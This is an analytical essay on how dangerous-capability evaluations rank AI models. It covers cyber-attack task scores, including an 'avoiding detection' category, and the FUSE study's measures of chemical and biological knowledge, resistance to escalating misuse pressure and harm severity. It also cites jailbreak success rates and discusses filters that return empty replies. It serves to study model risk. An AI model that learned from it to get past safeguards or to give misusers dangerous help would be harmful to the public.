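AISI keeps this limit for its long-term comparisons, partly because success rates without it are too high to calculate the length of task that models can complete. The limit restores some separation between models, but it understates what recent models can do, since AISI found that they benefit most from larger budgets.

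Irregular, a company that tests the security risks of AI models, also found small gaps on short tasks. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, GPT-6 Astra and OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored as follows:

| Short tasks | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated network attacks | 100% | 94% |
| Finding and exploiting flaws | 100% | 85% |
| Avoiding detection | 52% | 51% |

The same two models were much further apart on Zero Energy, a simulated company network with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both Astra models solved it in every completed run and that GPT-5.6 Sol never did. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) gives the counts as 12 of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 of 11 for GPT-6 Astra, which lost a twelfth run to an infrastructure fault.

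GPT-6 Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol on both Irregular's tasks and AISI's network, so a rank coefficient would show no disagreement between the two tests. But an evaluator who saw only the scores of 100% and 94% might have thought Astra was only slightly better, even though it could complete an attack that Sol could not.

Zero Energy also has a ceiling. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, but its true success rate could be as low as 78%, and GPT-6 Astra's could be as low as 76%. The network therefore cannot rank the two Astra models, nor could it rank several weaker models that all failed, as GPT-5.6 Sol did.

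ExploitBench has reached its ceiling too. In July, the leading American models averaged 76.2%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. An article on the Italian site noze, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 100%, but only 39.0% on a version that OpenAI rebuilt with flaws from the previous three months. The newer flaws may be harder, or the model may have learned about the older ones in training. Either way, the new version has room to separate strong models again. Its ranking of models still needs checking against other tests, because agreement with the old version would mean little now that the leaders have full marks there.

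### FUSE and the ranking of chemical and biological risk

For chemistry and biology, the broadest comparison of the same models is by Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *FUSE*. They tested 12 commercial models, released over 41 months, and measured three things:

- **Knowledge:** ability on 3,773 four-option questions in biology and chemistry. The researchers used a form of the Rasch model that allows for a 25% chance of guessing correctly.
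- **Defence:** how well the model resists a misuser over five rounds of increasing pressure, on a scale from 0 to 100. An AI judge scored 298 such conversations.
- **Harm:** how usable a misuser would find the answers to 200 open questions. The judge gave each answer that complied a severity from 0 to 100.

Expected harm combines severity with how often the model complies:

expected harm = (1 − share of questions without a compliant answer) × average severity.

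For example, Claude Opus 4.8 gave no compliant answer to 18% of the questions, and its answers to the rest had an average severity of 77.96, so its expected harm is 0.82 × 77.96 = 63.9.

The models rank very differently on these measures. In every column below, rank 1 is the most worrying, so the model with the weakest defence ranks first for defence. The knowledge ranks use the average of each model's biology and chemistry abilities.

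| Model | Knowledge | Defence | Severity | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 1 | 10 | 8 | 9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2 | 8 | 5 | 8 |
| Kimi K3 | 3 | 9 | 9 | 6 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 4 | 5 | 2 | 5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 5 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 6 | 11= | 1 | 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 7 | 11= | 4 | 12 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 8 | 7 | 7 | 11 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 9 | 1 | 6 | 2 |
| GPT-4o | 10 | 3 | 11 | 4 |
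| Claude 3 Haiku | 11 | 6 | 12 | 7 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 12 | 2 | 10 | 3 |

Jin and colleagues report these rank correlations, in which a higher defence score means stronger defence:

| Measures | Spearman's ρ | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge and defence | 0.56 | 0.02 to 0.88 |
| Knowledge and severity | 0.47 | −0.22 to 0.85 |
| Defence and severity | 0.33 | −0.28 to 0.78 |
| Defence and expected harm | −0.86 | −0.995 to −0.51 |

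The first three associations are weak to moderate, and none is significant after correction for multiple comparisons. With 12 models, a correlation has to reach about 0.57 to be significant even without that correction. Two of the three intervals include zero and the third starts just above it, but all three extend to a strong association, so the study cannot establish that the three measures are independent. Jin and colleagues claim only that the measures are not redundant.

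The strong link between defence and expected harm comes partly from the scoring. Some models' services returned empty replies instead of refusals, and the researchers counted these as safe in both measures. Knowledge has little relation to expected harm. Their ρ is −0.25, less than one standard deviation (0.30) from zero, the average for unrelated rankings.

The way empty replies are scored can greatly change a model's rank. Opus 4.8 did not comply on 18% of questions, refusing 1% in words and returning nothing for the other 17%. Jin and colleagues also calculated expected harm as if each empty reply had been a compliant answer of average severity. This raises Opus 4.8's figure from 63.9 to 77.2 and moves it from tenth place to first. The lower figure is better for judging the service as Anthropic offers it, while the higher one gives an idea of what could happen if someone got around the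 filter.

Empty replies may have affected the knowledge ranking too, because the researchers counted them as wrong answers. Opus 4.8 ranks second in chemistry but ninth in biology, while the older Opus 4.5 ranks ninth in chemistry but fifth in biology. In each subject, the gap between the two models is more than one unit on the log-odds scale and at least five times its standard error, so the reversal is not due to chance. A filter that blocks many biology questions could produce this reversal without any difference in knowledge. However, the two models returned empty replies about equally often in the defence test, so the filter may not fully explain it.

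The severity ranking depends on the judge, GPT-4o mini. It scored answers from GPT models 7.9 points higher than five other AI judges did on average, but answers from other developers' models only 1.4 to 2.6 points higher. Severity scores span only 8.6 points. Subtracting these differences would move GPT-5.5, which ranked first for knowledge, from eighth place for severity to below every model from another developer.

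Three human experts also scored 50 conversations and 50 answers. The rank correlation between their average scores and the judge's was 0.78 for defence and 0.63 for harm, but the judge's scores were 23.8 and 18.4 points higher. Jin and colleagues therefore use the judge to rank models, not to measure absolute risk. This is sensible, but a correlation of 0.63 leaves considerable room for error when models' scores are close.

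The knowledge test is also largely a test of ordinary science. Only 304 of its 3,773 questions concern specific hazards, and 265 of those are about chemistry. The models' accuracy ranking on the 304 has a correlation of 0.93 with their ranking on the full set, but DeepSeek V4 Pro replaces GPT-5.5 as the leader. Its lead is 1.3 points, smaller than the standard error of either score. We would expect a high correlation if general ability drives both results, so it is weak evidence that the full set measures hazardous knowledge specifically.

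The same study included a small hacking pilot with three models. All three scored between 98.7% and 100% on 75 knowledge questions, so those questions could not rank them, but their defence scores ranged from 31.6 to 61.2.

More data on safeguards are becoming available. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the chance that a single attempt will break a model's safeguards, with 54 models on its chemical test and 54 on its biological one. Three of the newest models rank the same way on both:

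| Model | Chemical | Biological |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% |

Two rankings of three models would match by chance one time in six, so the full set of models would be a much better basis for comparison. These figures measure how easily people can get dangerous help from a model, but not how good that help is.

### Comparing hacking with biology

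Four models appear in both the hacking results and *FUSE*. From strongest to weakest at hacking, they are GPT-5.5, Opus 4.8, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. DeepSeek's last place is inferred from comparisons with GLM-5.2, which lost to Kimi K3 on both tests the two shared but beat DeepSeek on AISI's narrow tasks and on The Last Ones.

The models rank in the same order on chemistry knowledge. On biology, Opus 4.8 drops to last and the other three keep their order, so two of the six pairs flip and τ is 0.33. The disagreement comes entirely from Opus 4.8's biology score, which a filter may have lowered. CAISI tested Opus 4.8 with its system-level safeguards off, while Jin and colleagues used the ordinary commercial service.

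General ability could explain the match with chemistry without any connection between chemistry and hacking, even though unrelated orders of four models agree perfectly only 4% of the time. CAISI's table gives a reason to suspect this. PortBench, its test of rewriting software in another programming language, ranks the four models with scores on both hacking tests in the same order as ExploitBench, while CTF-Archive, the other hacking test, ranks them differently. Four models are too few to prove that ExploitBench measures programming skill more than hacking, but their rankings give no sign that the two hacking tests share something that PortBench lacks.

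### Do question sets predict which model helps people most?

By late 2025, models outperformed PhD-level experts at answering open-ended questions, writing protocols and troubleshooting laboratory work, according to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*. Developers and governments often use question sets such as WMDP and the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers practical problems in virology experiments, as cheap substitutes for trials with people. If these question sets rank models as the trials would, the model with the best score should also help people most.

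The two biology studies that the CSIS explainer describes compared people who had AI with people who did not. Neither study ranked models, so they cannot show whether models would keep the order they have on WMDP or the Virology Capabilities Test.

*FUSE* offers a partial substitute, because it compares how well models choose the right answer (knowledge) with how well they write something a misuser could use (severity), though no novice tried to follow the written answers. The two scores put 22 of the 66 pairs of models in opposite orders, a τ of 0.33. This suggests that a multiple-choice ranking is only a rough guide to how useful a model's written answers are, although the judge's preference for GPT models makes the exact figure unreliable.

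The order could change again when people use the models. A novice may not know what to ask, misunderstand a correct answer or lack the manual skill to carry it out. If manual skill is the main obstacle, a model that scores 70% on virology questions may help no more than one that scores 50%. A model that prompts the novice to describe what went wrong and explains the next step clearly could then help more than one with a higher virology score.

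A trial would have to be large to rank models. If 10% of novices completed a procedure with one model and 20% with another, the organisers would need about 200 people per model for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. They would also need at least four models, because the ranking of three models would too often match the ranking from a question set by chance. The trial would therefore need at least 800 participants, more than five times the 153 in the laboratory trial that CSIS describes, and many more if the models were closely matched.

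A cheaper first study could use two models with very different scores on the Virology Capabilities Test, both without safeguards, and a task on which novices sometimes succeed. If the higher-scoring model did not help novices more, it would be hard to justify using the test to rank models that are only a few points apart.
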